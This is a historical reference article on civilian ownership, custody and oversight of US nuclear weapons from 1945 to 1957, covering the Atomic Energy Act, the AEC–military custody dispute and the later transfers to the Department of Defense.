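# Civilian oversight of military custody of dangerously powerful technology

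## What custody, safety and civilian control mean

Civilian oversight of military custody means that the armed forces hold a state's most destructive weapons, while people outside those forces make the main decisions about the weapons and check on the holders. States arrange this through laws, organisations and devices. The subject dates from the atomic bomb. Most of the vocabulary is American, because the United States has published more about its arrangements than any other nuclear-armed state. The same questions arise for biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, for the most capable artificial intelligence systems.

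On 13 July 1945, at the Trinity test site in New Mexico, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell signed a receipt for the plutonium that the Army would soon use there in the first nuclear explosion. Farrell was deputy to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime bomb programme. He gave the receipt to Louis Slotin, a physicist from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats this as the first formal transfer of the nuclear parts of a weapon from the scientists to the Army. Although the Army took formal charge of the plutonium that day, scientists were still handling it. According to Atomic Archive's *Bomb Assembly*, Slotin and two colleagues, Boyce McDaniel and Cyril Smith, were in charge of assembling the core in a ranch house.

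### Four powers over one weapon

Farrell's receipt established who was responsible for the plutonium, but not who owned it, who could vouch for its safety, or who could order its use. These are separate powers, and a state can give each to a different body.

Ownership is legal title and does not require physical possession. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the executive order that implemented it made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, the owner of everything the Manhattan Project had built. Around 1950, the AEC had eleven people at Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, while the armed forces had about 500, including two assembly teams of 77 and some 200 guards. The soldiers inspected, maintained and guarded the AEC's bombs under its supervision. According to the Department of Defense history, the AEC lacked the staff to do this work without them.

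Physical possession is the second power. The organisation that holds a weapon can be different from the military force that would use it, as well as from the weapon's owner. As late as January 1969 the National Guard, the part-time force of the individual states, manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States, some of them with nuclear Nike Hercules missiles. Guardsmen did not work for the Department of Defense (DoD, officially styled the Department of War since 2025), so the law barred them from custody of the warheads on their missiles. A federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

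Someone must also judge whether a weapon is safe enough to store, move or hang under an aircraft. In the United States, two departments share that judgement, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the official handbook on nuclear weapons from the Department of Defense (DoD). DoD holds a warhead for most of its life, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs and builds it. The Sandia laboratory designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Two of its engineers, Plummer and Greenwood, write in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that the designers are kept outside the military mainly so that safety counts as much as wartime performance.

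In the United States, only the President has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, an essay on nuclear command, control and communications, distinguishes this authority from the physical ability to use the weapons. He notes that for much of the early Cold War, an American bomber crew on airborne alert was physically able to deliver its bombs, whatever its orders were. The President, who had the authority, depended on other people to carry out an order.

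### The six duties of 1948

In May 1948 the armed forces wanted the AEC to hand over its bombs, and both sides needed to know what a handover would include. The Military Liaison Committee, the official channel between the services and the AEC, set out the meaning of "custody" on 26 and 27 May. As the Department of Defense history records it, a custodian had six responsibilities:

1. to account for weapons and their components, nuclear and non-nuclear;
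2. to protect them physically in storage;
3. to carry out operational and routine inspections;
4. to repair components where necessary, within the custodian's competence;
5. to make weapons available for training combat personnel, through inspections, drills and manoeuvres;
6. to make weapons available for scientific study, so that designers could improve them and the ways of storing and using them.

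The list does not include ordering a weapon's use or making the final judgment on its safety. Custody means storing and looking after the weapons, which is unusually demanding work. The last two duties also suit different custodians. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's atomic weapons organisation, argued that men who would use the bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that inspecting the stockpile was a form of research, and that soldiers could not become qualified to see what needed improving. Donald Carpenter, the committee's civilian chairman, thought the military had shown it could do everything except that research, and that the AEC could have access to the weapons to carry it out.

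The Department of Defense handbook now defines custody more narrowly, as the responsibility for controlling access to a weapon or its components, controlling their transfer and movement, and keeping the weapon secure. The 1948 list is more useful for comparing arrangements because it names separate jobs that different organisations might do. In that fuller sense, custody means physically possessing a weapon and having the duty to account for, guard, inspect and maintain it.

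### Removable capsules and sealed pits

A bomb's design determines whether two organisations can share possession of it. An implosion bomb of the 1940s was a large sphere of chemical high explosive with space at the centre for a core of plutonium or enriched uranium. The explosive squeezed the core until a runaway chain reaction began. In the early American designs the core, later known as the nuclear capsule, was a separate object that crews inserted only when preparing the bomb for use. Without the capsule, the bomb could still explode and kill everyone nearby, but only as a large conventional charge.

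In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an engineer's history of weapon safety, Stevens (2001) calls this form of control "absolute, not probabilistic". No fire, crash or lightning strike could cause a nuclear explosion in a bomb whose core was somewhere else. Only a deliberate act could, and a soldier attempting one would first have had to get the core from the AEC custodian, who kept it in a facility on the same site. Fitting the core took a crew about half an hour in the bomb bay after take-off. Plummer and Greenwood note that when a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion because the nuclear material was separate from the bomb body.

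Some later bombs had motor-driven screws that pushed the capsule in during flight. Stevens rates the safety of that arrangement as high but no longer absolute. Sealed-pit weapons followed in the mid-1950s. The factory permanently enclosed their fissile material inside the high explosive, which made better use of scarce material but meant that a custodian could no longer remove it and lock it away. Batteries changed at about the same time. The old ones needed charging and then lasted less than a month, so bombs in storage had no power. The new thermal batteries stayed inert until an electrical pulse set them off, and they kept indefinitely. Engineers spoke of "wooden bombs" because, in principle, they could be stored with no more care than a piece of wood. A sealed-pit weapon with a thermal battery always contained everything needed for a detonation.

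Safety then came to be defined by probability, and designers had to show that the chance of an accidental nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT was acceptably small. The limits for the first sealed-pit weapons ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, and the limit later became one in a million per exposure to an accident. The Department of Defense handbook uses that same limit for accidents. For ordinary conditions, before the weapon receives the enabling and arming signals, the handbook's limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.

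When nuclear weapons had separate capsules, a civilian agency could hold the capsules while an air force held everything else, and neither had a usable weapon. Sealed-pit weapons can't be divided this way, so whoever holds one has the complete weapon. Anyone who still wanted to divide control had to use another means, such as a coded lock.

### Always and never

The American political scientist Peter Feaver coined the usual name for the underlying difficulty, the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise, whether through accident, error or disobedience. The US government accepts both requirements in its Department of Defense handbook, under which a weapon must detonate on its target every time the President has authorized its use and must never detonate for any other reason.

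American designers first focused on "always", the requirement that a bomb work whenever it was used. Fissile material was so scarce in the 1940s that every bomb had to work, and Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses. Stevens describes how designers pursued this goal by installing duplicates of parts they did not fully trust, including spring-driven timers from household ovens. Once the stockpile grew, a joint civilian and military committee relaxed the goal to one failure in a hundred.

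The two demands conflict within the weapon's design. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a barrier that blocked all energy would make a weapon perfectly safe but useless, because some energy has to get in to set it off. Safety engineers therefore have to build a door into the barrier that nothing in a burning aircraft can open.

Keeping the capsule apart from the bomb is the clearest example of a measure that strengthens "never" but weakens "always". Plummer and Greenwood consider it the ultimate in detonation safety, since the weapon does not exist until someone assembles it. But assembly takes time, and as American planners came to fear a first strike without warning, they concluded that crews might not have enough.

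Under predelegation, a president gives commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower authorized this on 22 May 1957, and the instructions that followed supplied the title of Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Predelegation lets commanders use the weapons even if an enemy kills the president or cuts the telephone lines. But the permission is useless if the weapons have a lock the commander cannot open, so the commander must hold everything that a valid order requires. This also enables the commander to make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below, so preventing unauthorized use depends on the commander's integrity.

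Some safety measures do not involve this trade-off. Insensitive high explosive, which resists heat and shock far better than ordinary high explosive, adds weight and takes up space in a weapon but does not slow the response to an order.

### Civilian control as a further demand

Civilian control means that elected or appointed civilians, not officers, make the decisions that matter about a weapon. A state ruled by generals would lack it even if the state solved the always/never problem completely, which it could in theory do with flawless locks and a force that obeyed only the ruling general. Feaver and Geers therefore speak of a trilemma. American leaders wanted weapons that always worked, never misfired, and were under much tighter civilian control than ordinary arms.

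Walter Slocombe, a former US under secretary of defense, explains in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2006) why nuclear weapons strain the usual relationship between ministers and officers. A few people could cause immense destruction almost at once, and secrecy surrounds even the facts that a public debate would need. But he also observes a factor that helps ministers. Nobody has used these weapons in war since 1945, so a general has less of the combat experience that would normally outweigh a politician's opinion.

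Formal control can also be weaker than it looks. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that a president who alone may order nuclear use still depends heavily on military advice, and that whoever supplies the information and the criteria has enormous influence over the choice. Predelegation raises a related doubt. Its defenders can say that the president writes the terms, keeps the legal authority and can take back command once communications return. Its critics answer that legal control by civilians would quickly give way to actual control by officers. The critics have the stronger argument, because the commander's power begins when no civilian can supervise it.

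Feaver's book *Guarding the guardians* (1992), on American custody policy, supplies the two terms that most later writers use. Under assertive control, civilians keep close hold of the weapons, either directly or through devices and procedures that officers cannot bypass. Under delegative control, they trust the military with the weapons under general rules and step in only in exceptional cases. Narang's practical test for telling the two apart is what the force could do if it were cut off from its leaders. An assertive system "fails safe" because nobody in the field can fire, while a delegative one "fails deadly" because the people holding the weapons can still use them.

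Narang has used the distinction heavily in his own work but now finds it too static. He argues that every nuclear state gives people in the field the ability to fire at some point, and that states differ in when they do it. Britain's missile submarines carry all they need to launch even in peacetime. China appears to wait as long as it can, possibly until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike. Pakistan probably keeps tight central control in peacetime and would loosen it early in a crisis. This account improves on two fixed categories, because a country's peacetime storage rules may reveal little about who could fire a few days into a war. But the leader at the centre of Narang's system could be a general or a prime minister, so a force that fails safe is not necessarily under civilian control.

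### Civilian custodians and civilian commanders

"Civilian control" can mean that a civilian agency outside the armed forces holds the weapons, or that soldiers hold them under civilian command. Much of the American argument came from people using the term in different senses.

Nichols's case for a transfer in 1948 assumed the second arrangement. He wanted a chain of command that ran "straight and clean" from the president to the units that would fight, and he warned that putting two authorities in charge of one task invites confusion about who should act. Civilians would still have headed that chain if DoD had held the bombs, because the National Security Act of 1947 required a secretary of defense from civilian life who had not served as a regular officer within the previous ten years. But President Truman chose the first arrangement, declaring in July 1948 that custody of atomic weapons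 was "the proper function of the civil authorities", by which he meant the AEC.

When a separate agency holds the weapons, an officer who wants one needs the cooperation of someone who answers to a different superior, while in a civilian-led military, only the discipline of the officer's own subordinates and any locks on the weapon can stop an improper order. The separate agency is the stronger barrier, even though the eleven AEC employees at Site Baker could not have held off 500 soldiers. Because they were there, anyone who took a weapon without permission would have had to openly defy another branch of the government.

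Civilian oversight, in the strict sense, is outside checking by legislators, auditors, inspectors or courts who do not hold the weapons themselves. It requires neither of the arrangements above. The 1946 Act also provided for oversight, through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drawn from both houses of Congress. The committee held no bombs and had no place in the chain of command.

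## How a civilian agency came to own the American bomb, 1945 to 1948

When the Second World War ended, the Army held every American atomic weapon and ran the plants that made them, and Congress had not decided who should hold the weapons in peacetime. A legislature that wants a weapon in civilian hands can give a civilian agency legal title to it, restrict who may run that agency, and make it a crime for anyone else to build or acquire one. It must also decide who can make exceptions. Congress spent ten months on these questions, and most of the public argument was about who would run the agency.

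### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

War Department lawyers drafted the first bill in the summer of 1945 with the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy. The committee planned a nine-member commission of five civilians, two Army officers and two Navy officers, according to William Lanouette's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons* in Arms Control Today. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the resulting bill on 3 October, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. Many scientists from the wartime laboratories campaigned against it, and Truman withdrew his support. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill, which Congress amended and passed as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

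| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time; serving officers eligible | Five, full-time; no exemption for serving officers | Five, full-time, with no other employment |
| Role of officers | Could also fill the two top management posts | None | Must head the weapons division; also advise through a liaison committee |
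| Secrecy | Fines and prison for breaches | Looser rules, which General Groves thought weak | A broad class of "restricted data"; penalties up to death |

The management posts caused the most trouble for the May-Johnson bill. According to the Department of Defense history, active officers could have served as the commission's full-time administrator and deputy administrator, and critics expected those two to dominate a part-time board. But the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz writes in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that civilians would normally have held both posts, and that the president could have appointed officers only under certain circumstances, such as a declared security threat.

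Lanouette calls May-Johnson a bill to continue Army control of all nuclear programmes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, says that opponents attacked it as a "military" bill, "which was not entirely true". Wellerstein's description fits the clauses better, since the bill allowed officers to run the programme but did not require it. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge raised a more serious objection in a petition that Hinnershitz quotes, arguing that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the president or anyone else, and that secrecy rules could hide their decisions from critics. A commission outside the president's control would have weakened civilian control of the bomb even if all its members had been civilians.

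Both scientists and soldiers defended the bill. Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for it alongside Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the leading civilian organisers of wartime science. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, they argued that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. But May had allowed only one day of hearings, which angered the scientists who opposed the bill, and he had to add another. According to Lanouette, Groves also damaged his own case by refusing to give Congress classified information about the bomb.

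Truman set out his revised position in a letter of 2 February 1946, now at the Truman Library. He wanted a full-time, exclusively civilian commission, though former officers could serve, and he preferred three members to a larger group. Groves opposed McMahon's bill because it gave the military too small a presence and had weak security provisions. He also thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people.

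The scientists won less on secrecy than they had hoped. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was still debating the bill, and conservative members tightened it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the new commission released it. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face execution. Hinnershitz concludes that the scientists succeeded in getting the restrictions on sharing knowledge relaxed. The Act did instruct the commission to encourage the spread of scientific information, but its penalties were far harsher than the fines and prison terms the scientists had protested against in the May-Johnson bill.

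These rules later affected the quarrel over custody. Wellerstein notes that even empty bomb casings counted as restricted data, so airmen could not look at one without a security clearance and a full FBI investigation.

### The machinery of the 1946 Act

Time reported that the Senate debated and passed the bill in little more than two hours. The House passed it in July by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

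Congress gave ownership of the bomb to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Section 5 made all fissionable material in the country the AEC's property, and Section 9 required the president to transfer "all atomic weapons and parts thereof" to it. Section 6 barred anyone from manufacturing, transferring or acquiring an atomic weapon without the AEC's authorisation. The AEC could build bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

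The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's approval and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The clause on their appointment barred them from any other "business, vocation, or employment", a condition a serving officer could hardly meet, though it did not use the word "civilian". The director of the Division of Military Application, the AEC's weapons branch, however, had to be a member of the armed forces, and Congress waived older laws so that an officer could take the job and keep his commission.

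The armed forces also gained a Military Liaison Committee. McMahon had wanted no military control over the AEC. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose the committee as an amendment. Vandenberg said he would not accept "a single closed door" to the liaison committee or to the joint congressional committee that would oversee the programme. The AEC had to consult the liaison committee on every matter the committee considered military. The committee could not overrule the AEC, but it could take a complaint to the secretary of war or the navy, and either secretary could take it to the president for a final decision.

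Lanouette argues that this committee undermined the AEC's independence and soon dominated its discussions of weapons policy. However, its members failed to win custody of the bombs. They formally asked for it in November 1947 and pressed the case for eight months.

The most important exception, also in section 6, let the president order the AEC to hand weapons over to the services whenever he thought national defence required it. Congress set no limit on how many weapons he could transfer or for how long, and did not require the AEC's agreement. Civilian custody was therefore a default that the president could change by written order, so anyone who wanted to change or keep it had to persuade Truman.

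### Two chains of command at Sandia

The Manhattan Project handed its stockpile to the AEC in the last weeks of 1946. In January 1947 the secretaries of war and the navy created the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military organisation, to take over the purely military side of the wartime work. Groves was its first commander. The new organisation trained men to assemble and handle bombs, guarded the weapons and dealt with the AEC on daily operations, while the liaison committee handled policy.

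The two organisations shared Sandia Base, a military post near Albuquerque where the AEC's engineers worked. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes the confusion there in the summer of 1947. Colonel Gilbert Dorland was personally responsible for the weapon materials. He took orders about them from Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, but his military superior was the base commander, who reported to Groves.

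The AEC wanted its own manager, Carroll Tyler, to take charge of the stockpile. Groves replied that Tyler could not be responsible for it unless he commanded the troops guarding it, and proposed asking the president to transfer every weapon to the services. In the end, Groves and Captain James Russell, a naval officer on the AEC's staff, drafted a joint directive in a day. Hewlett and Duncan judge that the directive worked well. The liaison committee was still dissatisfied, because the services had no instant access to the bombs. On 12 November its chairman, General Lewis Brereton, wrote to the AEC that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them.

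The stockpile had been very small. On 3 April 1947 the commissioners briefed Truman on it. The written report left the number of weapons blank, and David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, told him the number aloud, which was about 13. None of the bombs was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them. The news shocked Truman. Wellerstein estimates that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken at least weeks to launch.

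### The military's case

The dispute became urgent in 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the first Soviet moves to restrict access to Berlin. On 11 March Truman called in Lilienthal and General Kenneth Nichols, the incoming head of the Special Weapons Project, and told them he would not tolerate another year of squabbling. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, had reorganised the liaison committee under a civilian chairman, Donald Carpenter. In late May Carpenter took the committee's members and four of the five commissioners to New Mexico to hear both sides.

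Nichols argued for unity of command, meaning that any bomb in a war plan should be under the same commander as the forces that would carry out the plan. The confusion at Sandia supported his case, since Dorland did answer to two authorities. But in 1948 the armed forces could not offer a single command either. Air Force leaders wanted the Special Weapons Project to report to them for operations, and the Navy refused to give up its right to use atomic weapons on certain targets. Forrestal did not get even an interim agreement on these matters until August, a month after Truman had ruled on custody, so a transfer in July would still have left authority over the weapons divided.

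Supporters of military custody argued that a surprise attack would leave no time for one agency to hand bombs to another. Their argument grew stronger on 24 June, when Soviet forces cut the last ground link to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. The handover, however, was a small part of the delay. Lilienthal told Forrestal that, in tests, a message from the president had reached Sandia within thirty minutes.

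Assembling the bombs took far longer. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), planners in early 1948 could count on two assembly teams, each able to finish one bomb every 24 to 36 hours. At that rate, fifty bombs would have taken 25 to 38 days. General George Kenney, who commanded the Air Force's atomic bombers, expected to wait up to five days before a single loaded aircraft could take off. Changing the custodian would have done little to shorten these delays unless it also produced more trained teams.

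Readiness was a stronger argument for military custody when weapons were stored abroad. Lilienthal admitted to Forrestal that the AEC could not keep custody of bombs at bases in England. When Truman first released complete weapons to the military in 1951, they went to Guam.

The military also argued that its crews needed experience with the bomb. Forrestal wrote to Truman that the men who would deliver it had to know its possible defects and the alterations it might need in an emergency, and had to trust both the weapon and their own skill. The secrecy over bomb casings shows that the complaint had merit. But the AEC could give crews the access they needed without surrendering custody. By 1950 the AEC was still the custodian, and the Special Weapons Project's roughly 1,500 trained people had acquired the experience Forrestal wanted by inspecting and maintaining the stockpile under AEC supervision.

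### The AEC's case

Norris Bradbury, his laboratory at Los Alamos and the commissioners based much of their case for civilian custody on the complexity of the weapons. Hewlett and Duncan compare producing a bomb in 1947 to developing and building a modern aeroplane. Most of the scientists who had built the first bombs were gone, and there were no production lines or printed operating manuals. In May 1948 General Robert Montague, the commander at Sandia, told visitors that his teams were already performing all the essential tasks of custody. Commissioner Lewis Strauss was unconvinced, because the poor state of the new storage sites made him doubt the military's technical ability.

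In 1948 the AEC was largely right that the armed forces were not ready to take over the weapons. Wainstein and colleagues report that the liaison committee itself had to admit that the forces did not yet have the staff or training, and Forrestal's own memorandum asked for four months to prepare. But the objection that the weapons were too complex for soldiers did not hold for long. In June the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, discussed whether soldiers could learn to inspect and test the weapons. Most thought they could, given time, and the advisers suggested transferring part of the stockpile as a compromise. By about 1950 the soldiers at Site Baker and the other storage sites were doing the work that Bradbury had thought too difficult for them.

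Bradbury had better evidence for the tie between custody and research. In April and May 1948 the United States tested three new bomb designs in Operation Sandstone, at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. The first yielded the equivalent of 37,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 20,000 for the Nagasaki bomb. Bradbury told the visitors that the results had made virtually every component of the stockpiled weapons obsolete. Los Alamos could not just send replacement parts. Many of the bombs would have to go back to Sandia for rebuilding, so any transfer to the military would be temporary.

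Carpenter's offer of access for scientists covered inspection but not the rebuilding of a whole stockpile. Commanders might resist rebuilding in a crisis because the bombs being rebuilt would not be ready for use. Nichols accepted that the AEC would still make major modifications. If the services had also agreed to return weapons on request, most of Bradbury's objection would have disappeared, so his case supported a right of recall more clearly than permanent civilian custody.

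Lilienthal's main argument was about civil responsibility. He held that the bomb was unique and had the widest political and international implications, and that the 1946 Act concerned the president's constitutional powers. He also suspected that the military were using custody to force answers to larger questions, such as whether the country would use the bomb and against which targets. Wellerstein finds two further motives in Lilienthal's journals. Lilienthal thought the military far too eager to use atomic bombs, and he wanted to protect the AEC's independence.

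The argument depended on whether a separate agency gave the president any protection that a civilian secretary of defense did not, a question that staff numbers and assembly times cannot settle. Forrestal, the secretary of defense, was a civilian too, and he assured Truman that the services had no thought of limiting the president's freedom of action. But events that spring suggested that a separate agency might add some protection. James Webb, the budget director, told Lilienthal that Forrestal had been unable to make the Joint Chiefs of Staff follow an instruction from Truman, who had then summoned them and given each a written reprimand. Webb thought it "a terrible prospect" to hand atomic bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

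### Truman's refusal

Truman decided against a transfer before he heard the two sides together. On 30 June he told his counsel, Clark Clifford, that he would oppose one for as long as he was in the White House. On 15 July he told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Forrestal had not asked for any officer to have that authority. Lanouette stresses that nobody disputed the president's authority to order use, and that the quarrel was over who administered the weapons. But Truman evidently believed that the two were connected, and he had some reason to, because an officer who held complete bombs and the aircraft to deliver them could physically have used them without the president's order.

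The formal hearing took place on 21 July. Forrestal left the presentation to Carpenter, who had never met with a president before. Carpenter nervously read a long memorandum aloud while Truman squirmed in his chair. Lilienthal handed over a paper on the technical problems and talked informally about civilian control. Truman said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it. Two days later he told Forrestal that he had decided against the transfer. He announced the decision on 24 July without sending Forrestal an advance copy of the statement.

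Truman gave his reasons in a letter that reached Forrestal on 6 August. He cited public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing methods of custody and inspection, and the general world situation. He did not claim that the armed forces were incapable of holding the bomb. The research argument was Bradbury's. The existing methods owed much of their efficiency to the soldiers who already guarded the weapons and helped maintain them.

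Truman gave Forrestal another reason in private. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman said the decision rested on political considerations connected with the coming election, and that they could look at the question again afterwards. The election cannot have been the whole explanation, because in April 1949, five months after winning it, Truman told the AEC's scientific advisers that he had decided the matter and had no reason to think he would change his mind.

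## How possession passed to the armed forces, 1950 to 1967

For nearly two years after Truman refused in July 1948 to transfer custody to the armed forces, the AEC kept every part of every American bomb, apart from short loans for exercises. The armed forces then acquired the stockpile in stages, the last in 1967. Congress never voted on these transfers. A president ordered each one under a power in the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress kept that power almost unchanged when it rewrote the Act in 1954. Wellerstein points out that civilian custody ended through many small decisions rather than a single one.

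Department of Defense custody figures, some of them declassified later, show that most of the transfer to the armed forces happened under President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953.

| 30 June | Weapons in AEC custody | Weapons in DoD custody | DoD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
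| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

### Bomb bodies without capsules, 1950

In the spring of 1950 an AEC staff study recommended giving DoD custody of the non-nuclear parts of the stockpile, along with routine maintenance of the capsules. Soldiers were already doing most of this work. According to the Department of Defense history, DoD's general counsel advised in April that no law prevented the change. On 14 June Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 Mark 4 bombs without capsules for training. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project wanted to prove that its teams could assemble bombs for days on end at the rate the war plans required.

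On June 25, 1950, North Korea invaded the South. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to store more bomb bodies in England, and Robert LeBaron, who now chaired the Military Liaison Committee, persuaded the AEC's commissioners to support the request. The next day, Gordon Dean, the AEC's new chairman, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, took it to Truman, who agreed. Twenty days later, Truman also approved storing bomb bodies on Guam and on an aircraft carrier.

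Storing the bulky part of a bomb at an overseas base meant that only the capsule would have to cross the ocean in an emergency. This mattered because bombers were moving to overseas bases and the war in Korea had left the Air Force short of cargo aircraft. The AEC kept all the capsules in the United States, so neither organisation held a usable nuclear weapon overseas.

### Nine complete bombs, April 1951

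In early April 1951 Dean found out that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons, and he telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the transfer when he met Dean on the afternoon of 6 April. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody, and nine bombs went to Guam in late June. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, Truman never released any other complete weapons.

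Truman did not need the AEC's agreement, but Dean saw the transfer as a defeat. A short AEC history of custody, sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), quotes Dean as calling the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" over part of the war reserve. Dean did have the impression that Truman would consult the AEC and the State Department before any decision to use the bombs.

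The official reason for the transfer was national defence. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review of a 2025 book about Truman, summarises the book's political explanation. Truman was about to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, so he released the bombs to show support for the military while insisting that it answered to civilians. Documents can hardly confirm an unspoken bargain, but Truman dismissed him only five days after the transfer order.

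The Joint Chiefs' conduct also suggests that readiness was not the only consideration. That same spring, the AEC and the liaison committee proposed giving DoD a capsule for every bomb body already overseas, but the Chiefs rejected the offer as "untimely". By then, at least one AEC commissioner thought the agency's custody was "an empty concept".

### Military readiness as the test, 1952 to 1954

On 10 September 1952 Truman approved principles that the Joint Chiefs had proposed. DoD would have custody of all weapons stored outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. The AEC would keep the rest. In 1948 the armed forces had to justify taking any bomb from the AEC, but under the new principles they stated how many they needed.

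Even with the principles in place, the president still had to order each transfer, and DoD still held only the nine bombs the following June. The principles did resolve a technical dispute from 1948 by giving AEC scientists access to weapons in military custody, both to study them and to modify or rebuild them. This met most of Norris Bradbury's objection to a transfer. DoD officials soon drafted a plan to take over the entire stockpile, but the secretary of defense dropped it after consulting the secretary of state and Dean.

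The Department of Defense argued for a full transfer again in the spring of 1953. In *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, its acting secretary wrote that atomic weapons were "not basically different from other weapons", since each was one part of a larger system that the department already ran. He complained that two organisations were duplicating each other's work, and that arranging storage with the AEC gave outsiders access to war plans. That access was also a reason to keep the AEC involved, because civilians who knew where the bombs were going could have warned the president about a deployment he had not approved.

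On 20 June 1953, Eisenhower took a smaller step, letting DoD hold capsules for the bomb bodies it already had overseas. This applied only where the United States could store capsules without another government's consent, and no site could have more capsules than bodies. In practice, this limited them to Guam and aircraft carriers. In 1954, after talks with the British and West German governments, DoD obtained permission to keep complete weapons in both countries.

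In December 1954 Eisenhower approved a plan to disperse weapons to operating bases in the United States as well. By then DoD's requests, if met, would have given it about 45 per cent of the stockpile. Lewis Strauss, now the AEC's chairman, proposed that the AEC keep custody of dispersed weapons wherever they were, but the commission sided with DoD. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, recognised that military custody of so many weapons might alarm the American public, the allies and the Soviet Union, but he thought DoD should time the transfers to limit the reaction rather than accept a lower state of readiness.

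### The 600-kiloton rule

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) resisted the transfer of hydrogen bombs. In August 1955 Eisenhower decided that weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about thirty times that of the Nagasaki bomb, would stay in AEC custody even at military bases. He allotted smaller weapons to the regional military commands, which could move them between their own storage sites.

The two agencies worked out interim rules for the larger weapons that September. The AEC would post a small detachment at each base. Its custodians would keep the capsules in buildings or compartments that the AEC controlled, or stay with them in transit. Nobody could put an active capsule into a high-yield bomb unless the custodian approved and was present.

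This was a real barrier, but it had an obvious weakness. The AEC relied largely on military communications to reach its own custodians, so any order to release or withhold a capsule would probably have arrived over a military circuit.

Commanders found the arrangement awkward within months. Wilson wrote to Strauss in April 1956 that crews had to place the capsule in the bomb's insertion mechanism before loading the bomb into an aircraft. Bombers sent away for safety before the AEC released the capsules would therefore carry incomplete weapons and have to land again before they could attack. At sea, an enemy could work out what a ship was carrying from the presence of an AEC civilian, "however well disguised by a cover plan".

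### Officers as the AEC's custodians

Wilson proposed appointing military officers as the AEC's agents. He wrote that they would be "equally amenable to orders", so the AEC would lose nothing. On 4 June 1956 the AEC agreed to withdraw its civilians from warships, ammunition ships and the vehicles and aircraft that carried weapons. A Designated Atomic Energy Commission Military Representative would take custody in their place. In February 1957, at Eisenhower's direction, the two agencies extended the system to every base that held high-yield weapons.

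The representative was usually the commanding officer of the base or ship. On paper, this officer answered directly to the AEC for the largest bombs and to a military superior for everything else. The June agreement also allowed crews to load complete weapons into aircraft.

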